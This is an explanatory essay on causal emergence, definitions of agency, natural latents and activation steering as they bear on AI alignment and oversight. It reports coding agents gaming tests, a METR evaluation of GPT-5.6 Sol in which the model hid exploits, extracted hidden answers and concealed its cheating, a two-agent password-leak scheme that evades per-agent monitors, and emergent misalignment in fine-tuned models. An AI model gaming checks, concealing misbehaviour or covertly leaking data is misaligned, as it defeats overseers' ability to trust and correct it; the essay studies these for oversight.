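Hoel also thinks that purposeful actions lead to the same result by many routes. When a reader asked how Romeo gets past the wall, he replied that the mechanism doesn't matter, because the causal path is multiply realisable. Romeo might climb, dig or bribe a guard, and his desire to reach Juliet would predict the result in each case. List and Menzies would call this causal relation realisation-insensitive.

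Agents also outlast their parts. A body keeps replacing its atoms, so a causal relationship among particular atoms soon disappears, while a relationship among a person's habits and desires may last for years. Hoel describes this as a difference in "causal fit" and thinks it makes causal emergence more likely.

Hoel's most unusual claim is that interacting with the environment may create new causal relationships among a brain's states without adding any connections inside it. He imagines Romeo's brain first in isolation, where these relationships may be sparse, and then in contact with the world, where its outputs can affect its later inputs.

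Two on-off switches illustrate this. At each step, switch B copies switch A, while A changes at random. The pair has an EI of 1 bit, because its present state determines the next state of B but not of A. Suppose something in the environment then copies B back to A. The present state now determines the next state of both switches, and EI rises to 2 bits. An AI model that writes notes to a file and reads them later has a similar loop through its environment, so testing the model without its files could miss causal relationships that matter in use. The increase in EI is consistent with supervenience as long as the microscale includes the environment.

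Hoel doubts that purposive behaviour could exist without causal emergence, though he accepts that causal emergence can occur without purposive behaviour, as in the four-state chain. A counterexample to his doubt might be an ideal computer, whose circuits already have the maximum CP of 1, running a program that reads the rules of a game and searches for the best move. If someone changes the rules, the program chooses different moves, which looks purposive. Hoel could reply that the maximum score belongs to the whole computer and that an agent is only part of it, but the computer could contain both the player and the game.

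The objections to EI also apply to this argument. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch told Quanta that EI might track something real, but asked whether it measures the kind of causal power people feel they have when they act. At the time, Hoel described his work as more of a mathematical theory than an account of particular physical phenomena.

### Goals as a way of predicting

On the deflationary view, people talk about goals because it helps them predict. Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do: from the laws of physics, from what it was designed to do, or from the assumption that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. He calls the third the intentional stance. It is much easier to predict a chess program by assuming it wants to win than by tracing the currents in its circuits, and this works whether or not anything inside the program deserves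 the name "wanting". Aaronson could accept all of this, and so could Dewhurst, who regards emergent macroscales as real patterns.

A weakness of this view is that some things accidentally behave as if they had a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Nothing could reduce the flow of water better, but the rock isn't trying to reduce it.

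Kenton and colleagues use the rock to criticise an earlier proposal, under which a system is an agent if stating an objective makes its behaviour much shorter to describe. Because this test depends only on what a system actually does, the rock might qualify as an agent. The test also works poorly for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, since the description of its behaviour is already too short to compress.

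### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would probably change its price if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock would stay the same if someone widened the pipe.

They illustrate the definition with a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Because of some ice, it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time and slips to the other side the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

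0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese will choose right. But a mouse might also choose right out of habit, or because it likes the right-hand square. To find out, an experimenter could change how slippery the ice is, where the cheese usually lies, or both, and let the mouse learn from many trials. Here is what four different mice would do:

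| Ends up on the chosen side | Cheese is on the right | Wants cheese | Wants the right-hand square | Heads for the cheese but ignores the ice | Always chooses right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% of the time | 90% of the time | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 75% | 10% | Left | Right | Left | Right |
| 25% | 90% | Left | Left | Right | Right |
| 25% | 10% | Right | Left | Left | Right |

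All four mice choose right in the original conditions, so nobody could tell them apart just by watching. Their choices in the other rows distinguish them. The mouse with a fixed habit is not an agent on this definition. The mouse that wants the right-hand square is an agent with a different goal, since it adapts to the ice but doesn't care where the cheese is.

The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changing every trial from changing a single trial after the mouse has settled on a policy. If an experimenter secretly moves the cheese once, the mouse will make its usual choice however much it wants cheese.

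In Kenton and colleagues' causal models, each variable is paired with a second one that represents how its value is determined. For the mouse's position, the second variable is the chance of slipping. If changing the chance of slipping or the usual place of the cheese changes the mouse's rule for choosing, the model has arrows from those variables to that rule. Their algorithms use such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives of those decisions. The arrows seem to run backwards, from an action's consequences to the action. They note that this fits Scott Garrabrant's idea that agents let the future influence the past through their models of the future.

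On this account, "the mouse went right because it wanted cheese" is a causal claim that an experiment can refute. But the experiment only changes facts about the world, such as where the cheese usually is, so it does not identify a state in the mouse's brain that represents cheese. To show that such a state exists and affects the choice, researchers would have to intervene on the brain, as they do on neural networks with interchange interventions.

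The definition does not use EI or CP, so a system can meet it whether or not its macroscale scores higher than its microscale. It is more useful for AI safety than Hoel's argument because a developer can apply it without first settling which scale has the most causal power.

### Testing an AI system

Some systems are agents only if we include the process that created them. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still turn it on in cold weather. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its design process is.

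They treat reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its actions, similarly. Once training ends, the policy is fixed and generally would not adapt if its actions began to have different effects. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. An AI system can therefore behave in a goal-directed way in familiar conditions and keep following its old policy when that policy no longer serves the goal.

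Language models are harder to classify. A model's weights are normally fixed while people use it, but a user can tell it in words that the consequences of its actions have changed. Kenton and colleagues mention telling people about such a change as an easy way to inform them. If the model then chooses a different action, it has adapted in the relevant sense, even though the rule that links its inputs to its outputs hasn't changed.

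Suppose a coding model keeps editing the tests that check its work, and its developers suspect it does so to make them pass. They could tell it that separate tests that it cannot edit will decide the result. If it stops editing, that is some evidence for their suspicion. If it continues, it may be acting out of habit, or it may not have believed the message.

The model might also take the message as a sign of disapproval, so the message could change several things at once, as a diet can change both LDL and HDL. To separate these effects, the developers could run other trials in which they express disapproval but say that the edited tests will still count. A model that edits only to pass should keep editing in those trials and stop only when editing no longer helps, while one that wants to please its developers should stop in both kinds of trial.

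### Causal emergence during training

Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, looked for causal emergence inside reinforcement-learning agents. They trained neural networks on six simulated tasks, from holding a pendulum upright to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They used two kinds of network, one with memory and one without, and two learning algorithms for each task. They ran each combination ten times, for a million steps per run.

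At 21 points in each run, they froze the network and recorded ten test episodes, which makes 50,400 episodes in total. (The paper gives the interval between these points as 5,000 steps, but 21 points spread over a million steps would be about 50,000 steps apart.)

Their measure belongs to the same family as Ψ, so it measures prediction from recorded activity, not the effects of interventions. It is the sum of downward causation and causal decoupling, the two kinds of emergence that *Reconciling emergences* distinguishes. They recorded 64 activations from each network, but the calculation is unmanageable with that many parts, so they split the activations into two groups and averaged each group. The scores therefore describe how two averages behave and can miss synergy among the activations within a group.

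Pigozzi and Levin next asked whether causal emergence changed in the direction of higher reward. They described how it changed over time by features such as its trend, range and number of peaks, reduced these to two dimensions, and estimated the direction in which reward increased. They then scored how closely causal emergence moved in that direction, from −1 (the opposite direction) to 1 (exactly that direction). The global score compares the start with the end, and the local score averages over individual steps.

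| Task | Global score | Local score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lunar lander | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pendulum | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Two-legged walker in two dimensions | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Two-legged walker in three dimensions | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Crafter | −0.95 | 0.00 |

They conclude that causal emergence follows a slow reorganisation of the network, not moment-to-moment changes in reward. They call the global scores strong, but two are modest and the score for Crafter has the wrong sign. They suggest the agent may spend longer exploring early in that task.

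High scores are also likely by chance in two dimensions, where two random directions score above 0.35 or below −0.35 about 77% of the time. The scores for causal emergence were significantly higher than those from random projections. But they did not differ significantly from the scores for standard measures, such as the entropy or overall size of the activations, so the result is not specific to causal emergence.

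A second experiment used measurements from the first 20% of each run to predict the final reward. Causal emergence predicted it better than any one of five standard measures in all six tasks. The five measures together did better than causal emergence in four tasks, equally well in one, and worse in one. Adding causal emergence to the five improved the predictions in three tasks and did not worsen them in the others. This suggests that causal emergence summarises much of the information in the standard measures and sometimes adds a little.

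The comparison omitted the reward the agent had earned so far, which is the first thing a developer would check. Each task also had only 40 runs, from four combinations of network and algorithm. If some combinations learn better than others, a measure might predict well partly because it reflects which combination a run used.

Pigozzi and Levin acknowledge that their results do not establish that causal emergence drives learning, and they plan to test whether changing it directly affects how well an agent learns. They also suggest that agents form "selves" as they learn and that causal emergence may capture this, but the averages of two groups of activations are weak evidence for this.

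"Alignment" in the paper's title means alignment with reward, which can differ from what people intend. If a designer wanted a craft to land but mistakenly rewarded it for hovering, an agent that learned to hover perfectly could still have a global score of 1. The measure also doesn't identify what an agent is trying to achieve, since two agents with opposite goals could have the same level of causal emergence.

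### Agents made of other agents

Companies and states consist of agents, and people often treat them as agents too. One question that Everitt and colleagues say a theory of agency should answer is when a group of agents becomes a "meta-agent". In *Hierarchical Agency*, a published conversation with the AI model Claude, Jan Kulveit calls such a group a superagent and its members subagents.

Kulveit says he has no satisfactory account of what separates a superagent from agents who happen to be together. In practice he relies on Dennett's intentional stance and asks whether it makes sense to model the group as an agent. Doing so is often useful for a corporation, which may have a strategy and beliefs about its market, but less useful for a crowd in a shopping mall.

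He thinks AI alignment needs a mathematical theory of such systems, and compares the present situation with the study of conflict before game theory. The theory should represent groups and their members as the same type of object, which rules out a model in which agents vote and produce a contract, because a contract is not an agent. It should also include goals at every level and describe conflicts between levels, such as a corporation that wants its employees to be more loyal, or a group that gains agency at its members' expense.

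Kulveit would apply the same theory inside a single AI model. Training might produce one part that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness, and the model's overall values might change as these parts interact. A person can also have conflicting wishes, so a system that tries to do what its user wants needs a way to handle them.

One commenter asked if the important question was simply whether the agents at the top of the hierarchy are aligned. Kulveit replied that a superagent is not necessarily more powerful than its members. A university's Tea Appreciation Society, for example, has some agency, but not much. His answer is a reason not to assume that the highest level is always in control. So far, though, he has set out only the requirements for a theory.

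### Coordination in a guessing game

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) measured whether groups of language models coordinate. In his game, each agent proposes a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and don't know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

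The game is hard for agents that all behave alike. Suppose the target is 55 and ten agents each propose 5, for a total of 50. They hear "too low", and each adds 1, making the total 60. They then hear "too high", and each subtracts 1, returning the total to 50. If five agents had added 1 and the other five had kept their numbers, the total would have been 55.

Riedl first ran 7,150 games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using groups of 3 to 15 agents. Each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%, so a group of 15 had a little over a third of the odds of a group of 3. For the main experiments, he used groups of ten and randomly assigned each group one of three kinds of prompt: the rules alone, the rules plus a persona for each agent with an occupation and personality, or the rules and personas plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. He also tested models from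 Meta, Google and Alibaba.

One of his measures is Ψ, with the group's total error as the higher-level feature. He uses another to test whether two agents together predict their joint future better than either does alone, and a third to test whether three agents predict the group's error better than any two of them. To check that the results were not due to chance, he mixed up which agent had made which guess and, separately, shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another. He needed these checks because the games are short, and measures of information tend to come out too high on short records.

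Riedl found signs of emergence under all three prompts. Groups given only the rules showed strong synergy over time but little alignment among the agents. Personas gave the agents stable differences, but only the groups also told to think about others combined those differences with a shared direction.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) also analyses this study. The most useful detail it reports for oversight is that neither synergy nor redundancy predicts a group's success by itself, but their interaction does (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Redundancy means that the agents respond to the same goal, and synergy means that they make different contributions to it. A group can therefore have high synergy and still fail, so a high emergence score is poor evidence that a group is pursuing a goal.

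Because Riedl assigned the prompts at random, the experiment supports the claim that prompts change how groups coordinate. His information measures are predictive, and he makes no causal claim about them beyond the order of events. He also doesn't claim that groups do better than single agents. This game could hardly show that they do, because one agent controlling the whole total could find any number from 1 to 100 in at most seven guesses by repeatedly halving the range.

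### When to oversee the group

A group needs oversight of its own when its members' actions are harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose two agents want to leak a password made of 0s and 1s. For each digit of the password, the first agent posts a random digit. The second posts the same digit if the password's digit is 0 and the opposite one if it is 1. Each agent's messages are random on their own, so a monitor that reads only one agent learns nothing about the password, however good the monitor is, while one that reads both can recover all of it. The information about the password is purely synergistic, meaning that it is available only from the two agents' messages combined.

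Suppose a company runs a hundred pricing programs, none of which ever changes its policy, and each month replaces the least profitable ones with copies of the most profitable. If customers' behaviour changes, the mix of programs adapts even though no single program does. Under the definition in *Discovering Agents*, the company's selection process is then the agent, in the same way that a training process is. If the most profitable programs happen to mislead customers, the process will spread them even if nobody intended it. An auditor who examined each program would find no sign that it adapts to profit.

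Developers can also test whether a group's behaviour depends on particular members by replacing them. If the group still reaches the same result after developers swap one agent for another, an explanation that names the first agent includes unnecessary detail. If the result disappears, that agent deserves closer attention. One swap is not enough, because several agents could fill the same role.

The best level for monitoring a group may not be the best level for changing it. Riedl measured coordination across whole groups but altered it through the prompts of individual agents. In the password example, a developer might detect the leak only by reading both agents' messages, but then stop it by shutting down either agent.

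A reader asked Hoel whether the lower levels of a goal-directed system can have goals of their own. He had no proven answer, but said it depends on whether higher-level causes replace lower-level ones or add to them. Overseers can't wait for this to be settled. Treating a group of agents as the only real agent would be risky, because any one member with access to a password could post it without help from the others.

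## Specifying goals in high-level terms

To give an AI system a goal, developers have to decide which facts about the world count as success. They can't list the position of every molecule, and nearly all of that detail would be irrelevant anyway. They also don't want to define success by the system's own inputs, because someone who asks a robot for a clean room wants the room to be clean, and a camera image of a clean room is only evidence of that. The goal therefore has to name a macro variable, such as how clean the room is. People infer this variable from what they see, and many arrangements of molecules can realise the same value of it.

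In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that human values mostly depend on latent variables, which are the unobserved variables in a person's model of the world. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latent in this sense, since people infer them from light and sound. He argues that human values depend on what these variables actually are, rather than on anyone's estimates of them. People want strangers to be happy, including strangers they will never meet or affect, so their choices reveal little about this part of their values.

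In his example of how an AI could learn the wrong variable, the AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include mass graves, but can't object to a genocide that the pictures don't show. The AI may conclude that people mind mass killings only when the news reports them.

### When the system's model lacks the variable

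An agent may replace its model of the world with a better one in which its goal has no clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology is the set of states and things that a model contains. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so it can no longer tell which states are better.

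One solution is to define the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because developers care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

De Blanc would rather translate the goal from the old model to the new one. In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four places, then discovers that it has five. De Blanc's program searches for a map from the new places to the old ones, and another map back, that let each model predict as accurately as possible what happens in the other. Causal abstraction compares two models in a similar way. In the best of ten runs, the new middle place is split about evenly between the two old middle places, and each end of the new corridor corresponds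 to the same end of the old one, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. His example is also easy, because the agent can see when it is at an end of the corridor, whichever model it uses.

Translation is harder if nothing in the world corresponds to the variable. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If the AI uses the person's model, it will make plans for ghosts that don't exist. If it uses its own model, this part of the person's values may be undefined.

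One commenter replied that developers shouldn't impose a general formula for matching models. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and the commenter thinks an AI should learn how people would want it to handle these discoveries. The commenter also warned against simply substituting the AI's beliefs for a person's. If an AI believed the moon was made of blue cheese, it could make plans the person had good reason to distrust, even if it had learned their values perfectly.

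### When an unwanted realisation counts as success

A macro variable can also be a bad goal when everyone's model contains it. Suppose developers want a coding agent to write programs that work, and give it the goal of making a program's tests pass. The macrostate "passed" has two realisations: the agent has written a working program, or it has exploited a bug in the tests. Here are some invented odds for an easy task and a hard one:

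| Task | What the agent does | Chance that the tests pass | Chance that the program works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Writes the program | 95% | 95% |
| Easy | Exploits the tests | 60% | 0% |
| Hard | Writes the program | 5% | 5% |
| Hard | Exploits the tests | 60% | 0% |

An agent that maximises its chance of passing will write the program when the task is easy and cheat when it is hard. Developers who check its work only on easy tasks will find nothing wrong.

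"Passed" is ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol, because a program can pass either by working or by exploiting the tests. An optimiser makes the ambiguity worse. If an experimenter gave the two realisations equal weight, as Hoel does, a program that passed would have a 50% chance of working. But on the hard task, the agent always exploits the tests, so the real chance is zero. In effect, the agent sets the weights, and it favours whichever realisation is easier to reach.

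The developers could add a monitor and count a pass only if the monitor finds no cheating. If it catches 80% of exploits, cheating on the hard task still succeeds 12% of the time, compared with 5% for honest work. If the only penalty for getting caught is the failed attempt, the monitor has to catch about 92% of exploits before honest work is the better choice. On a task where honest work succeeds only 1% of the time, the monitor has to catch over 98%.

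### METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

A similar ambiguity affected an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The nonprofit research group METR (2026) tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The evaluation had over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

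METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

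| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The lowest and highest estimates use the same runs, but they differ by a factor of more than 20 because only one of them counts cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other evidence, it thinks the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best models at the time.

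The usual method also depends on detecting cheating, since any that METR missed would count as success. METR adds that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The results show that a model can reach a macrostate in ways its evaluators did not want, but not whether OpenAI's training caused this by rewarding passes.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was obvious enough to detect. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. In terms of the coding example, "no detected cheating" also has two realisations: honest work and cheating that the monitor misses. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.)

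### Natural latents

If some variables appear in any good model of the world, developers could use them to state goals that would survive a change of model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions under which this must be true. They consider two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two separate regions of a gas. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

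- Mediation: once someone knows Λ, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: someone can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Someone can measure it in either region, and once they know it, the exact movements of molecules in one region give almost no further information about those in the other.

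Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but use different latent variables to explain them. If Alice's variable is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, the theorem implies that Bob's variable determines Alice's. This is because mediation requires Bob's variable to account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes Alice's variable, since it can be read from either one alone.

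Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must therefore be recoverable from each of them, which is the redundancy condition.

The four-state chain is an exact case. Let X₁ be the present state, X₂ the next state and Λ the macrostate, A or B. X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ. If the macrostate is A, the next state is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 whatever the present state, so mediation holds too. If Bob tracks all four states separately, his variable determines whether the chain is in A or B. If he groups them into {1,2} and {3,4}, it doesn't, because {3,4} contains a state from each macrostate. This is consistent with the theorem because Bob's grouping fails mediation. Within {3,4}, the exact state still helps to predict the next one.

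Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents in many systems where one feature persists while the rest becomes random. In Jansma and Hoel's system of two four-state cycles, the cycle the system is in is not a natural latent between one step and the next, because the position within the cycle gives a further 1.28 bits of information about the next state. After 20 steps, the starting position gives less than a thousandth of a bit about the current state, so the cycle is very nearly a natural latent between the first state and the last.

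The theorem also allows for small errors. Wentworth and Lorell imagine that Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two results usually agree, but they can differ if the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's true bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

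These results could resolve some ontological crises. De Blanc's agent lost its goal because it had defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If it had instead defined temperature as what separate regions of a gas have in common, any new model that predicted and explained those regions as well as the old one did would still contain that variable. Wentworth argues in *Why Care About Natural Latents?* that natural latents can help with the pointers problem by connecting a network's internal model with a person's.

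The guarantee has limits even when all its assumptions hold. A natural latent may not exist for a given pair of observations. Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, because the division affects which latents are natural. In the parity system, parity is a natural latent between one state and the next, but not between the two digits, because neither digit alone reveals it. The theorem also proves only that a translation exists. People would still have to discover which of a network's activations carry the variable, and tests of maps between levels have their own problems.

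### Noise and small disagreements

Exact natural latents are rare. In an example from the June 2026 post *two classical answers to what do two variables share*, Alice has a random binary digit and Bob has a copy of it. The digit is an exact natural latent. If a new random digit replaces Bob's copy 1% of the time, the two digits still share 0.955 bits of mutual information, but nothing informative that Alice computes from her digit is certain to match what Bob computes from his.

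A follow-up post, *approximate natural latents have exact prices*, calculates how large the errors must be. In one example, Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls of the same biased die, and the die's bias fully explains why their runs look alike. Adding Bob's rolls doubles Alice's sample, which halves the variance of her estimate of the bias and gives her about half a bit of information. This is true however many rolls she has seen, so neither of them can ever know as much alone as they know together. The post infers that an AI's version of a concept will always differ slightly from a person's.

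Half a bit may not matter much in practice, because longer runs give more information about the bias, making half a bit a smaller share of the total. Carol's coin also suggests that coarser variables are easier to share. Two people with long runs of flips will usually agree on whether a coin favours heads, even if they disagree about the third decimal place of its bias.

The assumption that Alice and Bob make identical predictions is a bigger problem. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example in which Alice is almost sure that a channel copies a million-bit message perfectly, while Bob is almost sure that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to convert either to the other's view. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire message, and Bob's is empty.

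The post describes a way to construct latents that avoids this failure in the example, and proves a general but weak limit on the disagreement. One commenter doubted that a person and an AI model would differ as Alice and Bob do, even though they learn from different data. Another saw nothing wrong with the result, arguing that a short scientific paper can rightly change how researchers divide up a whole field.

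Wentworth and Lorell had also hoped to show that a looser kind of natural latent, which the observations don't fully determine, always implies one of the stricter kind. They report in their post introducing the paper, also called *Natural Latents*, that the proof had a fatal flaw.

### Whether networks share human concepts

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that many kinds of mind will converge on the same high-level summaries of the world. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes this. Wentworth and Lorell give indirect evidence for the hypothesis. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of things it could mean. Researchers have also found what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks, though people are more likely to notice concepts they already have.

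Other evidence comes from comparing networks. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that more capable networks converge on a shared representation of reality. One of their measures is the fraction of each item's nearest neighbours that two networks have in common, where an item might be a picture or a sentence. If the three nearest neighbours of "cat" are "dog", "lion" and "tiger" in one network and "dog", "lion" and "mouse" in the other, the overlap is two thirds.

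Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded across the two networks, and measured the scores that arose by chance. After this correction, most of the convergence on global measures disappeared, but the agreement about nearest neighbours remained.

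*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) argues that the important distinction is between which items are related and how far apart they are. The paper links the items in each network with the shortest possible set of connections, then counts how many connections two networks share. This global measure still rose with the networks' capability after the correction. When the distances also had to match, agreement fell and the trend flattened. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) argues that the correction itself can hide global convergence because of how it handles the best match over many layers, and that the question is still open.

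None of these comparisons includes people, so they are weak evidence that networks share human concepts. Networks that agree about which things are similar can also disagree about where one concept ends and another begins. For example, two networks could both represent clever shortcuts as similar to exploits but disagree about which solutions count as exploits, and a goal such as "solve the task without cheating" depends on that distinction.

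A network can also have a concept without pursuing it as a goal. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. The concealment is some evidence that the model could tell misbehaviour from acceptable work. If it could, the misbehaviour was not due to a missing variable for that distinction.

### Whether causal emergence would pick out what people care about

Hoel's measures might help developers choose the variables for a goal, although neither he nor Wentworth and Lorell propose this use. A variable with a high score has predictable effects, which makes it easier to learn about and control. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents, and human language may favour reliable variables for similar reasons. In Jansma and Hoel's five-state example, the grouping with the largest gain was also the one most people would choose.

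A small extension of the coding example suggests a difficulty. Suppose an agent attempts similar tasks one after another. After a pass of either kind, it is equally likely to solve the next task or cheat on it. After a failure, it always fails again. The scores are as follows:

| Description | EI (bits) | CP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved, cheated and failed are separate | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Passed (solved or cheated), or failed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
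| Solved, or not solved (cheated or failed) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both of Hoel's theories favour "passed" over "solved". "Passed" is also causally closed and an exact natural latent between one attempt and the next. The one distinction the developers care about, between passing and solving, makes no difference to anything in the model, so all of these measures discard it.

A defender could fairly reply that the model leaves out the user. Suppose the model follows a single program instead of repeated attempts. Solving the task leads to a program that works, while cheating and failing both lead to one that crashes, and the program then stays as it is. With all five states separate, CP is 0.42. Grouping "solved" with "works", and "cheated" and "failed" with "crashes", raises CP to 1, and no other grouping reaches that value. The measure now separates honest work from cheating, but only because someone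 included the user's program in the list of states.

Adding more consequences won't always help, because people also care about things that have few consequences. Whether a stranger on a remote island is happy may have almost no effect on anything else, so a measure based on effects gives little reason to distinguish happy from unhappy states. A high score also doesn't show which value of a variable is good, such as whether a program should work or crash.

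Causal emergence therefore seems more useful for checking a proposed goal than for finding one. Once developers decide which outcomes matter, they can test whether all the ways of realising a macrostate lead to those outcomes equally often. In the coding example, "passed" fails this test if the outcomes include whether the program works.

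## Controlling a model through high-level variables

Training is an indirect way to give a model a trait such as honesty. Researchers have also tried to find a trait inside a trained model and change it directly. If the trait is a good macro variable, changing it should change the behaviour people associate with it, even on untested prompts, without affecting the model's other abilities.

### How steering works

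Activation steering adds a vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, to a model's activations while it writes an answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this to personality traits and called the results persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in words. It then has four steps:

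1. Collect the model's activations on answers that show the trait and on answers that don't.
2. Average each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the persona vector.
3. Add a multiple of the vector to the model's activations to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to suppress the trait.
4. Measure how strongly the new answers show the trait.

Real layers have thousands of neurons, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose their activations average (4, 1, 2) over polite answers and (1, 1, 6) over rude ones. Subtracting the polite average from the rude one gives (−3, 0, 4), which has length 5, and scaling it to length 1 gives (−0.6, 0, 0.8). The rudeness score for any activations is the sum of each activation times the matching number in this scaled vector. The polite average scores −0.8 and the rude average 4.2. Adding five times the scaled vector to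 any activations raises their score by 5.

The score is a macro variable because many patterns of activation share each value. Steering produces the pattern that has the new score and is closest to the original. Eberhardt and Lee thought this kind of intervention was more realistic than Hoel's, which averages over all microstates. Adding a vector shifts the score rather than setting it, so a researcher would have to clamp the score at x to carry out do(score = x).

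Developers can also monitor the trait by tracking the score without changing it. The textbook suggests subtracting a persona vector to remove traits that a model picked up by accident during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). It also describes later work that made two vectors for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions and found that researchers could combine them.

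### Persona features and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice in any of eight fields. One model, trained on wrong car maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

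To find out what had changed inside the models, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature. Their dictionary had 2.1 million features, of which 64 were active at a time. They narrowed these down as follows:

1. They ran GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on 44 test prompts, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
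2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at the same strength.
3. For the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths and kept the highest one at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.
4. They subtracted the strongest features from the misaligned models to see if this improved the models' behaviour.

The researchers identified ten features that could cause misalignment in the original model and suppress it in the fine-tuned ones. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. When the researchers strengthened this feature in GPT-4o and offered it one wish, the model asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives.

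The fourth step is an important check against luck. Someone who tries 1,000 directions and keeps the best may have found it partly by chance, but a direction that did well by chance would be unlikely to have the opposite effect when subtracted from separately trained models.

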